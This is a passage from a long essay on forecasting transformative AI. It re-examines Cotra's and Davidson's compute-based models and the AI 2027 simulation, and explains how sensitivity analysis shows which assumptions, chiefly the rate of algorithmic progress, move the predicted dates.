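Alexander compared the inputs that Cotra and Davidson had used with figures Epoch had since compiled for 2020 to 2025. Both came close on how fast companies would raise their spending and how fast computation would get cheaper, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. But they greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. They expected efficiency to grow by about 30% a year, while Epoch estimated 200%, a tripling each year. Over a decade, algorithms would become about 14 times as efficient at the first rate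 and about 59,000 times as efficient at the second.

Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main component of the model, and that she expected many people to want to change it. Her main source, the study by Hernandez and Brown, covered only six programs, the last of which needed 44 times less computation than the first to reach the same score. According to Alexander, later research found that the measured rate can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Researchers had already found most of the savings on easy tasks but had far more left to find in frontier language models.

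Some of the error was a judgement call and some of it was unavoidable in 2020. Repeating the hand calculation for Cotra's model with different algorithmic rates separates the two. It starts in 2025 with 8.4 orders of magnitude to go, and money and hardware together grow 1.86-fold a year. If algorithms improve by a factor *a* each year from 2020 onwards, then:

years after 2025 = (8.4 − 5 log *a*) / (log 1.86 + log *a*)

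| Assumption | Yearly algorithmic gain (*a*) | Target reached |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rate | 1.32 | 2045 |
| Hernandez and Brown's rate, unadjusted | 1.68 | 2040 |
| Epoch's later estimate | 3.0 | 2033 |
| Epoch's later estimate, with physical compute also growing 3.6-fold a year | 3.0 | 2031 |

These dates don't account for the spending ceiling, which would delay the first one slightly. Cotra's decision to slow the published rate accounts for about five years, and evidence that Epoch gathered later accounts for the next seven.

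Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had noticed a related weakness about two years after the report. Cotra entered the rate of algorithmic progress as a single number instead of a range, so the model's final spread was too narrow. Hobbhahn also guessed correctly that the true rate would be higher. A range that included a tripling every year would have put more probability on early dates than the 8% Cotra gave to 2030. Growth rates affect the answer more than the choice of anchor does, and explaining why requires sensitivity analysis.

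### Re-running Davidson's model

John Crox did a similar exercise for Davidson's model in 2025. He used Epoch's trends to raise the model's growth rate for effective compute from about 2.5-fold a year to about 12-fold. This moved the predicted date of full automation from about 2040 to late 2034.

Crox's 2030 forecast also depends on a second change, to the compute needed for full automation. He judged that the best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, though he considered anything from 1% to 10% possible. In Davidson's model, AI that can do all the tasks needs six orders of magnitude more effective compute than AI that can do 1% of them. Crox put the effective compute of the 2024 systems at around 10²⁷ FLOP. If that is enough for 2.5% of tasks, full automation needs only about 2 × 10³² FLOP, almost four orders of magnitude less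 than Davidson's 10³⁶. This change alone gives 2032, and the two together give late 2028. Crox then assumed slower compute growth, because he expected money to run short, and built three scenarios. The central one gave 2027 or 2028, the aggressive one 2026 and the conservative one 2035, and he put the mean at 2030.

Epoch's growth rates supplied only five or six of the ten years, although Alexander presents 2030 as the result of putting Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model. The other years depended on the 2.5%, which Crox admits is hard to ground in data. So the correction replaced a poorly known parameter with a measured value but also introduced a parameter that nobody had measured.

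Alexander's growth factors also differ from Crox's. He says the old models predicted 3.6-fold growth a year and the later data show 10.7-fold. Their figures for the later data differ because they estimate growth in physical compute differently. Crox uses Epoch's estimate that the compute in leading training runs grows four- to fivefold a year. Alexander multiplies separate figures for spending, hardware prices and the length of training runs, which gives 3.6-fold growth in physical compute. Both then multiply by three to account for better algorithms.

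The figures for the old models are harder to reconcile. Cotra's trends from 2025 onwards multiply to about 2.5. But she also assumed a burst of spending before 2025 that would take training runs from 10²³ to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than fivefold growth a year, so an average that includes those years is higher. Alexander's 3.6 may be such an average, or it may be a mistake, because it is exactly the figure he gives for the later growth of physical compute alone. Crossing twelve orders of magnitude takes 30 years at 2.5-fold annual growth and less than 22 at 3.6-fold, whereas the difference between 10.7-fold and 12-fold growth changes the time by about six months.

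### Eleven data points and a curve that reaches infinity

The most detailed dispute over curve-fitting concerns *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story by Alexander in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in April 2025 with a simulation of when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. In June 2025, titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, went through the simulation's code and equations in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

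The simpler of its two methods extrapolates the trend in AI time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had measured horizons for models going back to 2019. The forecasters put the horizon for an 80% success rate at 15 minutes in early 2025. Their simulation continues the trend until the horizon reaches a threshold for superhuman coding. One forecaster, Eli Lifland, set that threshold at ten years of work, while his colleague set it at a month and a half.

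They gave a little under half the probability to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next 4.05, the next about 3.6, and so on. Infinitely many such doublings fit into a finite time:

4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

As a function of *t*, the number of years since the start, the horizon is:

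H(t) = 15 minutes × (1 − t / 3.75)^−6.6

This gives a horizon of about two hours after one year, 38 hours after two and almost 10,000 hours after three. At three years and nine months the horizon becomes infinite. The starting value doesn't affect that date, so an AI that started with a horizon of one nanosecond would reach an infinite horizon on the same day. One Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave a median date of 2035 for the superhuman coder and a most likely date in mid-2026.

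The AI Futures Project argues in its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that this is the wrong way to change the starting point. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a far weaker AI should also have a longer current doubling time, and the whole curve should shift to the right. That is a reasonable defence of the curve's shape, but the date when the curve reaches infinity still depends on two numbers, the current doubling time and the 10%. METR had found a doubling time of 3.5 months for 2024 and 2025, and seven months for the whole period since 2019. Using seven months instead of 4.5 moves the date back by 25 months.

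A backcast runs a model over the past to see whether it reproduces what happened. When titotal ran the simulation backwards, the results implied that AI research was moving 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools had sped up research by between 3% and 30%. The superexponential curve also missed METR's earlier measurements. The AI Futures Project blamed both problems largely on a bug in how the code estimated AI's contribution to research speed. With the bug fixed, the superexponential curve fits the past much better and the exponential curve fits worse. The AI Futures Project concedes that this was luck, because it had not run a backcast before publishing.

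A better fit would not settle which curve is right. METR had only eleven data points, and titotal fitted two different three-parameter curves to them almost equally well. One gives an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other a horizon of a few months. The critique ends with six curves, each with a plausible explanation for any data it misses. Under these curves, the superhuman coder arrives in anywhere from less than a year to never. The "never" comes from assuming that progress levels off, as scores on most benchmarks eventually do, and the early part of such a curve doesn't show where the plateau will be.

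The AI Futures Project agrees that many curves fit the data, and gives two arguments for its own. The first is that a time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, so an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The second is that long tasks draw on the same few skills, such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, so an AI that learns them for four-month projects has most of what it needs for eight-month ones.

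Neither argument establishes when the curve starts to bend. Growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end, which the authors consider conceivable but unlikely. Lifland tried to estimate the shape by judging, from his own coding experience, how much easier each doubling should be than the last, without looking at what his answers implied for the model. They implied about 7% per doubling from hours to weeks and about 30% from weeks to years, while the model had used 10% throughout. The forecast therefore depends on an argument and one programmer's intuition about long projects, and the data rule out only the worst fits.

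Fixing the bug that titotal found moved Lifland's median by nine months. Together with further fixes, most of them prompted by titotal and another reader, Peter Johnson, it moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. None of that shift came from news about AI. Hundreds of people had reviewed *AI 2027* before publication, by its authors' count, and almost a million had visited its website within weeks. But outsiders could find the mistakes only because the authors had published their code and not just a date. The authors had also offered to pay anyone who found errors.

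More data does not always remove the ambiguity. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on an index of many benchmarks began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this was an acceleration at OpenAI, and that progress at Anthropic sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's later acceleration to AI coding agents speeding up AI research. The blogger instead thinks each company gets one such jump when it adopts large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and that Anthropic adopted it later. Both explanations fit the scores, but if the blogger is right, there is much less reason to expect further acceleration.

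### Scoring a forecast before the event

titotal considered the second method in the *AI 2027* simulation, the one its authors preferred, worse in many ways than the first. They had fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of research problems in machine learning, but the code didn't use the curve. It used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves, which Lifland described as "informed" by the fit. They then added estimates for five further gaps between a top benchmark score and a superhuman coder. The gaps concern a technology that nobody has built, so no data exist to check them.

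Other parts of the models can be checked sooner. The AI Futures Project notes that each simulated run also predicts intermediate quantities, such as time horizons and coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up programming. Cotra's inputs, and one of her uncertainties, the horizon length, can now be checked against five years of data. AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, but they aren't transformative, so Alexander concludes that a horizon of seconds is too short.

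Probabilities for a deadline also become partly testable when the deadline arrives. Cotra gave transformative AI an 8% chance by 2030. Suppose a rival gave it 50%. If it arrives by then, the rival will have given that outcome about six times the probability Cotra did. If it doesn't, Cotra will have given that outcome 1.8 times the probability the rival did. A single event can't establish that a forecaster is reliable, but it can count heavily against one who called that event unlikely.

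These tests still do not cover the link between the inputs and the final result, such as whether 10³⁵ FLOP is enough for transformative AI. Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text after the first stage of its training, has the same problem. After OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of Biological Anchors, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Even a perfect forecast of compute or loss would not have shown what the resulting system could do.

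### What is left of compute

Cotra and Davidson used training compute, adjusted for better algorithms, as a proxy for capability. Since 2024, developers have increasingly raised capability without larger training runs. Most language models had used about a hundred times more compute for pretraining than for later stages of training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. Then researchers found productive ways to use more compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises solving problems and learns from the results. OpenAI focused on this for GPT-5, which used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

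Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures on Claude's training compute in December 2026 while arguing against safety limits based on loss alone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argues that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Cotra had assumed that the largest training run would reach 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. Her figure was for the largest run by any developer, so Anthropic's figures don't refute it. But some of the best systems in the world were trained with less physical compute than her model allowed for, and they arrived when it still put transformative AI decades away.

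Radar Digital also gives examples of capability improving without better pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored 12 points lower (137 to 149), the opposite of what loss alone would suggest. Small differences mean little, because the companies measure loss on different text and the tests used different settings.

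The relation can also shift in the other direction. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, with no comparable jump in measured capabilities. The forum writer gw (2026) suspects in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI was catching up after two years of stalled pretraining.

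Alexander wrote ten months before Kaplan that improvement since 2020 "really has come from compute". But by his own growth factors, physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so compute supplied only about 54% of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. Kaplan gives algorithms the larger share, but he describes one company's models, while Epoch's figures cover the industry.

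Effective compute includes algorithmic progress by definition, so if a developer gets more capability from the same number of operations, the efficiency factor rises and the equation still balances. A defender of the models can argue that the problems above therefore don't matter, but the equation would balance whatever happened. It can forecast only if people can estimate the efficiency factor's growth rate in advance, and researchers still disagree about how to measure its past growth.

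Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure by experiment how quickly training has become more efficient. They trained small models using combinations of public training methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. The combined gain is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, well below the threefold rate that rescued the Biological Anchors forecast. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, and they think that much of the value of better designs comes from making very large runs possible.

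Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, addresses the same complication. Many algorithmic improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In his hypothetical example, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Some of the apparent algorithmic progress then comes from scaling up compute, so a forecaster who assumes that compute will stall in 2030 while algorithms keep improving at the old rate will predict too much progress.

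Compute also has a second job, running the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula for this:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With the same amount of labour, ten times more research compute makes software progress 2.8 times faster. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The gain from research compute helps explain how Anthropic could spend that much while training most of its models on less than 10²⁶ FLOP, though part of the money also goes to running Claude for customers. Kaplan still ranks compute among the most important resources for AI research, perhaps the most important. Forecasters now have to track a company's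 total compute and how the company divides it, whereas early forecasting models needed only the size of the largest training run.

### What the early critics got right

Yudkowsky rejected the method of Biological Anchors from the start. He distrusted the anchors and expected a change in how people build AI that a steady rate of algorithmic progress could not represent. Similarly, an engineer in 1900 could not have built a working aeroplane by making existing designs a few per cent more efficient. Alexander replies that no such change had occurred by February 2026, since he doesn't count reasoning models as one. Kaplan's data somewhat weaken that reply, because they show how far a new training stage can move capability away from pretraining. Developers have nevertheless kept the same basic approach, training large neural networks on text, which is what Cotra had bet on.

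Yudkowsky also argued that if current methods would not produce transformative AI until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better methods first, so it would arrive before Cotra's date whether or not her approach was sound. This argument has held up well so far, but it did not give a date and would have supported 2045 as readily as 2030.

At the time, nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's elaborate model mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law, the steady fall in the price of computation, would continue. Alexander answers that every forecast has background assumptions and that working out their consequences is useful. Hardware prices turned out not to be the problem, but nostalgebraist had also mentioned in passing that the forecast for algorithmic progress depended on a single paper about image classifiers. The general complaint that a complicated model can depend on one or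 two rough guesses was correct.

Alexander argues that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to today's estimates, and that correcting compute growth as well would have made it look prescient. The rough calculation above supports him, giving 2033 after one correction and 2031 after both. Crox corrected both growth rates in a more complicated model and got late 2034, which is further from today's estimates but still much closer than the original forecast.

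There are two problems with treating this as a success for the method. First, nobody knew in 2020 which number to correct. Nostalgebraist mainly suspected the hardware estimate, and replacing Cotra's other guesses with equally plausible ones could have moved the date in either direction. Second, the corrected model agrees with what informed people now expect, but many of them based their expectations on the same trends in compute and algorithms, and some on these very models. The model will have forecast successfully only if transformative AI actually arrives around 2030.

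### What "cannot forecast" can fairly mean

The record supports a limited version of the charge that these models can't forecast. Modellers have not shown that they can date advanced AI to within a decade, and their published probabilities did not allow for the mistakes they made. Readers can't correct for this by shifting every date the same way, because the errors run in both directions. By current estimates, Cotra's and Davidson's dates were too late, while fixing the *AI 2027* simulation made its date more than two years later. Crox's aggressive scenario had AI automating the entire economy in 2026, but the year is almost over and this has not happened.

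Weather forecasters call a method skilful if it beats a simple rule, such as predicting that tomorrow will be like today. Nobody has shown that takeoff models have this kind of skill, because showing it requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and no takeoff has happened yet. For the same reason, nobody has shown that unaided judgement does better than the models.

The evidence suggests that the models do contain some information about the future. Cotra's forecasts for spending and hardware prices came close, and when her date for transformative AI began to look wrong, other people could trace most of the error to one input and replace it. Doubts about the model were also no reason to expect a later date. As Alexander points out, the uncertainty allows for earlier dates as well as later ones, and someone who dismissed the report in 2020 as guesswork had no better grounds for expecting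 transformative AI in 2080 than in 2030.

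## Sensitivity testing: which assumptions move the answer

Other researchers traced the error in Biological Anchors to one input, but only once they had five years of new data. Sensitivity analysis is meant to find such inputs in advance, by measuring how much a model's output changes when its inputs or equations change. It differs from uncertainty analysis, which measures how uncertain the output is overall. For example, Davidson's 10,000 random runs showed that takeoff might last less than a year or more than twelve, but they didn't by themselves show which of his guesses caused the spread.

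### Changing one input at a time

The simplest test is to hold every input at its best guess, change one of them and rerun the model. The years-to-target formula, which divides the gap in orders of magnitude by the logarithm of yearly growth, is small enough to test by hand:

| Gap | Growth of 3.6 times a year | Growth of 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 11 orders of magnitude | 19.8 years | 10.7 years |
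| 12 orders of magnitude | 21.6 years | 11.7 years |
| 13 orders of magnitude | 23.4 years | 12.6 years |

An error of one order of magnitude in the target moves the date by 1.8 years at the slower growth rate and by 1.0 year at the faster one. Switching from the slower rate to the faster one moves the date by almost ten years. At the slower rate, the target would have to be wrong by a factor of about 300,000 to move the date that far.

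Critics of Biological Anchors argued a great deal about the compute target, including the strange anchor based on nematodes. But Astral Codex Ten points out that deleting every anchor except the brain-sized network with a medium horizon would barely change the model's estimates. The median for that anchor is half an order of magnitude below the overall median, which shifts the forecast by less than a year. Cotra had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. Research effort should go to the assumptions that most affect the forecast, and a week spent looking for better evidence on the rate of algorithmic progress would probably have improved it more than a week spent on nematodes.

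The formula divides the gap by the logarithm of growth, so a 10% change in either has about the same effect on the answer. The growth rate mattered more because its error was larger: its logarithm was too low by almost half, whereas one order of magnitude is only a twelfth of the gap. An input's importance therefore depends on both how strongly the output responds to it and how wrong it could be.

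The AI Futures Project now uses a similar calculation. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates when a company will have an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful that the company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, guessed that AI already makes programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a twentyfold speedup. On those assumptions, it would arrive in about 21 months. Raising the threshold to 32-fold adds only three or four months, while lowering the present speedup to 1.04-fold, which he considers roughly the lowest possible value, adds almost two years. Better measurements of how much AI helps programmers today would therefore narrow the forecast more than debating the threshold would.

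### What one-at-a-time tests miss

Testing inputs separately doesn't show how they interact. In the years-to-target formula, widening the gap from 12 to 14 orders of magnitude adds 3.6 years at the slower growth rate, and switching to the faster rate subtracts 9.9 from the original estimate. Adding both effects to that estimate gives 15.3 years, but changing both inputs in the formula gives 13.6, because the wider gap adds fewer years when growth is faster.

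The result also depends on the values of the other inputs. The AI Futures Model, the successor to the *AI 2027* simulation, has a parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor. A value of 0.9 gives the same accelerating time horizons as the earlier simulation, and a value of 1 gives exponential growth. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (Thomas Kwa, February 2026) reported that changing this parameter alone could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

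Kokotajlo's settings give a smaller effect. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, switching from his accelerating curve to an exponential one delays the automated coder by five years, to 2034. If the time horizon also doubles every four months, as it has recently, the automated coder arrives in 2030 even with the exponential curve. How much the curve's shape matters therefore depends on the present doubling time and on how long a time horizon an automated coder needs.

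The more inputs a model has, the fewer of their possible combinations are covered by changing one input at a time. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) represents every combination of three inputs as a point in a cube, with the best guess at the centre. Changing one input at a time never reaches the corners, where several inputs are extreme at once. With ten inputs, all the tested points lie inside a ball that fills only 0.25% of the ten-dimensional cube. The share would be smaller still for the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters.

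One-at-a-time testing is enough only if the model is linear, so that each input has the same effect whatever the others are. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and could confirm that fewer than a tenth of the models were linear, yet about a third of the papers used one-at-a-time tests. These tests appeal to modellers because they are easy to interpret and because models crash less often when only one number changes. A fuller analysis can also produce a range so wide that the modeller would rather not publish it.

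One-at-a-time tests are still good for finding out how a model works. A reader of the AI Futures Model noticed that changing the doubling difficulty growth factor from 0.90 to 1.00 lengthened the period between the automated coder and superintelligence from 2.7 years to over four, although the parameter was supposed to affect only the period before the automated coder. One of the developers tried slowing the present doubling time instead, so that the automated coder arrived at about the same date as under near-exponential growth, and the later period came out the same length. The later start had probably moved the whole takeoff into years when the model assumes computing power grows more slowly.

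### Changing every input at once

Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together and then works out how much of the variation in the output comes from each one. The commonest version uses Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. The first-order index for an input is:

index = variance of the average output as that input changes / total variance of the output

The average runs over all values of the other inputs. An index of 0.7 means that learning the input's true value would, on average, remove 70% of the variance. The first-order indices usually add up to less than one, and the remainder comes from interactions between inputs. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) also describes a total index, which measures an input's whole contribution, including its interactions.

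Suppose compute starts at 10²³ FLOP and the target is between 10³³ and 10³⁷ FLOP. Compute grows by a factor of between 3.6 and 10.7 each year, and all values in both ranges are equally likely on a logarithmic scale. The growth rate then accounts for 77% of the variance in the date when compute reaches the target, the target for 22%, and their interaction for the remaining 1%.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies sensitivity testing to the software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI software, which then does more research, with hardware held fixed. In this model, the loop keeps accelerating only if efficiency and capability improve fast enough relative to research effort. Tadepalli defines efficiency as how much research a given amount of computing power can do on tasks AI has already learned, and capability as the share of research tasks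 AI can do at all.

The loop accelerated in 49% of 200,000 random draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the variance in whether it accelerates, while learning all five other inputs together would remove 24%. The remaining 31% comes from interactions between efficiency progress and the other inputs. The loop never accelerated in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it accelerated in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

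Some much-debated inputs had little effect on the result. Tadepalli let the elasticity of substitution range from 0 to 0.83, yet it accounted for only 2% of the variance. Growth in time horizons accounted for almost none. Both inputs affect only the capability condition, which held in 85% of draws, so changing them seldom changed the result.

*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) notes that Sobol indices require independent inputs and a single number as output. The method also needs roughly *r*(*p* + 2) runs for *p* parameters and a sample size of *r*. For the AI Futures Model, with 33 parameters and a sample of 1,000, that would be 35,000 runs, which is feasible because they would take about ten hours at roughly a second each. Independence is harder to satisfy because the model's developers deliberately correlated some parameters. They assumed that if AI quickly improves at coding,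 it probably also quickly improves at choosing which experiments to run.

### Changing the equations

Varying the parameters leaves the equations alone, so it can't reveal structural uncertainty. For that, someone has to build a different model. Kwa did this in about 15 hours by reducing the AI Futures Model to eight parameters:

yearly change in *S* = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1 − β)

*f* = logistic(*v* × [log(*C* × *S*) − log *E*])

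*S* is software efficiency, *L* is human research labour, *C* is compute, and *f* is the fraction of AI research that AI can do. As in Davidson's model, people move to the tasks that AI can't do, so at 99% automation each remaining task gets a hundred times as much human labour. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find.

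The second equation makes *f* follow an S-shaped curve as effective compute, *C* × *S*, increases. *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the research, and *v* sets how steep the curve is. Better software automates more research, which lets people concentrate on the rest and leads to further software improvements.

Kwa drew the parameters from ranges based on educated guesses, such as 25% to 50% for the share of AI research that AI could already do in January 2026. The median run reached 99% automation in 2032. In most runs, research output was 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035.

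Kwa tested each parameter by fixing it at a series of values and drawing the others at random. A high β and a shallow automation curve delayed the result most. Raising β to 0.9 on its own moved the median only to 2034, and a date after 2036 required a shallow automation curve as well. The split between labour and compute had little effect because both grow quickly in the model.

The simpler model leaves out accelerating time horizons, full automation and the possibility that more AI labour on one task can make up for a shortage on another. It also doesn't treat judgement about which experiments to run as a separate skill. METR's note concludes that the AI Futures Model's results are "fairly robust to simplifications". This is useful evidence that AI could automate almost all AI research by the early 2030s even if that model's most speculative features are wrong.

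Kwa's model leaves out the doubling difficulty growth factor, but it is still uncertain whether progress will accelerate in the way that factor describes. Kwa assumed that it won't, as a deliberately cautious choice, and his model's dates vary less partly because of that assumption.

One reader objected that the larger model had so many parameters that people had to trust whoever had estimated them. Its developers replied that some parameters matter much more than others, that the five main sliders on their website control the most influential ones, and that visitors can switch off certain features. These controls make the model easier to explore, but one of the influential parameters was the growth factor that nobody knew how to measure. By August 2026 the developers were giving more weight to estimates based on how much AI speeds up coding, partly because disagreement about the growth factor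 led to such different dates.

Revisions to the *AI 2027* simulation show how much the equations can matter. With every parameter at its median, the accelerating version of that simulation gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, and the later AI Futures Model gave December 2031. The developers attribute about one year of the delay to new parameter estimates and another to slower projected growth in compute and staff. The other three years come mostly from changes to the equations. The developers reduced the effect of AI assistance before full coding automation, partly by correcting a bug, and accounted for the computing power that researchers need for experiments. Varying the old model's parameters could not have revealed the effect of experiment compute, because none of them represented it.

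### Who chooses the ranges

Any global analysis requires choosing how far each input may vary, and these choices can reverse the ranking of the inputs, even in a formula with only two. For the last three rows of this table, the target takes the median value of each of Cotra's anchors, with the weights she gave them, leaving out the 10% beyond the evolution anchor.

| Range for the target | Range for yearly growth | Variance due to growth | Variance due to target |
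|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ to 10³⁷ FLOP | 3.6 to 10.7 times | 77% | 22% |
| Cotra's anchors | 3.6 to 10.7 times | 30% | 68% |
| Cotra's anchors | 2.5 to 3.1 times | 6% | 94% |
| Cotra's anchors | a single number | 0% | 100% |

Cotra entered the rate of algorithmic progress as a single number, as in the last row, so a formal analysis would have assigned it no importance. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the analysis could have identified it as crucial if she had used a range. The third row makes this doubtful. It combines her trends for spending and hardware with the two algorithmic rates she had considered, her own and the faster one in her main source. Those two rates differ so little that the analysis would still have favored more work on the anchors.

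It would have helped only if she had allowed for a rate well outside the published evidence. She had reason to, because she knew she had hardly researched the subject. Modellers should give a wide range to an input that nobody has studied, but they can easily give it a narrow one because they have seen only one or two estimates.

Saltelli's remedy is sensitivity auditing, an extension of sensitivity analysis for models that inform policy. The auditor also checks whether modellers have exaggerated or understated the uncertainty in their inputs. Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues made the wider case in *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (2020), a manifesto published in *Nature* early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They ask modellers to vary everything uncertain at once, including the equations, and not to add detail for its own sake. They also ask modellers to be open about the values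 behind their choices, avoid false precision and admit what they don't know.

One example from Saltelli and colleagues is a World Health Organization projection of up to 190,000 COVID-19 deaths in Africa. The upper figure came from raising ten uncertain probabilities by 10% each, with no evidence that 10% was the right amount for any of them. Another example is the US Department of Energy's model for assessing a nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain. It had 286 sub-models and thousands of parameters, but estimates of how long water would take to seep down to the waste varied a thousandfold. Saltelli and colleagues argue that this one uncertainty made the size of the model irrelevant.

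An audit of today's takeoff models would probably start with algorithmic progress, where the range is still disputed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how long the compute needed for a given result takes to halve: eight months, six months and seven and a half months. A modeller who saw only these might test gains of 2.8 to 4 times a year. But MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the gain between 2023 and 2025 at 16 to 60 times a year, while Patel and Han's experiments with small models gave 1.9 times a year.

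If physical compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, these rates close a gap of twelve orders of magnitude in 5 to 14 years. The highest rates probably overstate progress at the frontier, because they measure how little compute later developers need to match an existing capability, and they include gains from later stages of training. Still, the agreement of the other three is not reason enough to leave them out. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* identifies software progress as the subject most in need of better evidence, as Tadepalli's indices also suggest.

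A simple precaution is to repeat the analysis with different ranges. Epoch AI did this for Davidson's model by running a second set of simulations with a more aggressive distribution for the compute that full automation requires. Epoch called its ranking of the parameters "superficial".

Widening the input ranges doesn't account for factors that the model omits. Tadepalli's model includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the computing power they need for experiments. Tadepalli acknowledges that this need could stop the loop, and the formula in his other work on software progress gives research compute almost as much weight as labour. The finding that efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty therefore applies only to uncertainty within this model. Adding experiment compute could reduce that share or make a different input the largest source of uncertainty.

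### When models agree

In the August update, Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of predicting the automated coder gave basically the same answer. One used time horizons, another used coding uplift and the third used AI companies' revenue. He took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident.

The three methods use different data to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs, so their agreement is some evidence about that threshold. But the same simulation then calculates when effective compute will reach it, so an error there would shift all three dates together. Kokotajlo also chose the inputs for all three. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first. The developers had also just corrected the shared simulation to include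 the time needed to retrain a model before it can benefit from a new algorithm, which slowed their predicted takeoff.

Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model also share assumptions. In both, the share of research that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and software research gets harder according to the same kind of equation. Kwa also took some of his parameter ranges from other timelines models. If AI can't do some essential research tasks however much effective compute developers have, both models will be wrong in the same direction, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

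Agreement is worth more when people can identify the assumptions a result depends on and check them separately. Tadepalli's finding that efficiency is a likelier bottleneck than capability is a partial example. In 80% of draws, efficiency progress was slower than capability progress relative to what the loop requires, whether or not it was fast enough. That comparison doesn't depend on how fast research effort is growing, because Tadepalli measures both against the same growth, which cancels out. It does assume that a task's length determines whether AI can do it, and that the lengths of METR's test tasks are typical of AI research. Researchers could check both assumptions by recording what AI researchers spend their time on.

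Whichever anchor is used, an error of one order of magnitude in the compute target shifts the forecast date by only a year or two, provided that growth stays fast. At 1.8-fold growth a year, the rate in Cotra's model after spending reaches its ceiling, each order of magnitude takes about four years. At 1.25-fold growth it takes more than ten. If investment in computing power stalls and algorithmic progress slows with it, the dispute over how much compute transformative AI requires will matter a great deal again.

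## Structuring disagreement: will AI bring explosive economic growth?

Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs matter within one model. When groups using different models reach different conclusions, researchers first have to find out whether the difference comes from the inputs or the equations. Energy economists faced this problem in the 1970s and developed a procedure for it.

### The Energy Modeling Forum

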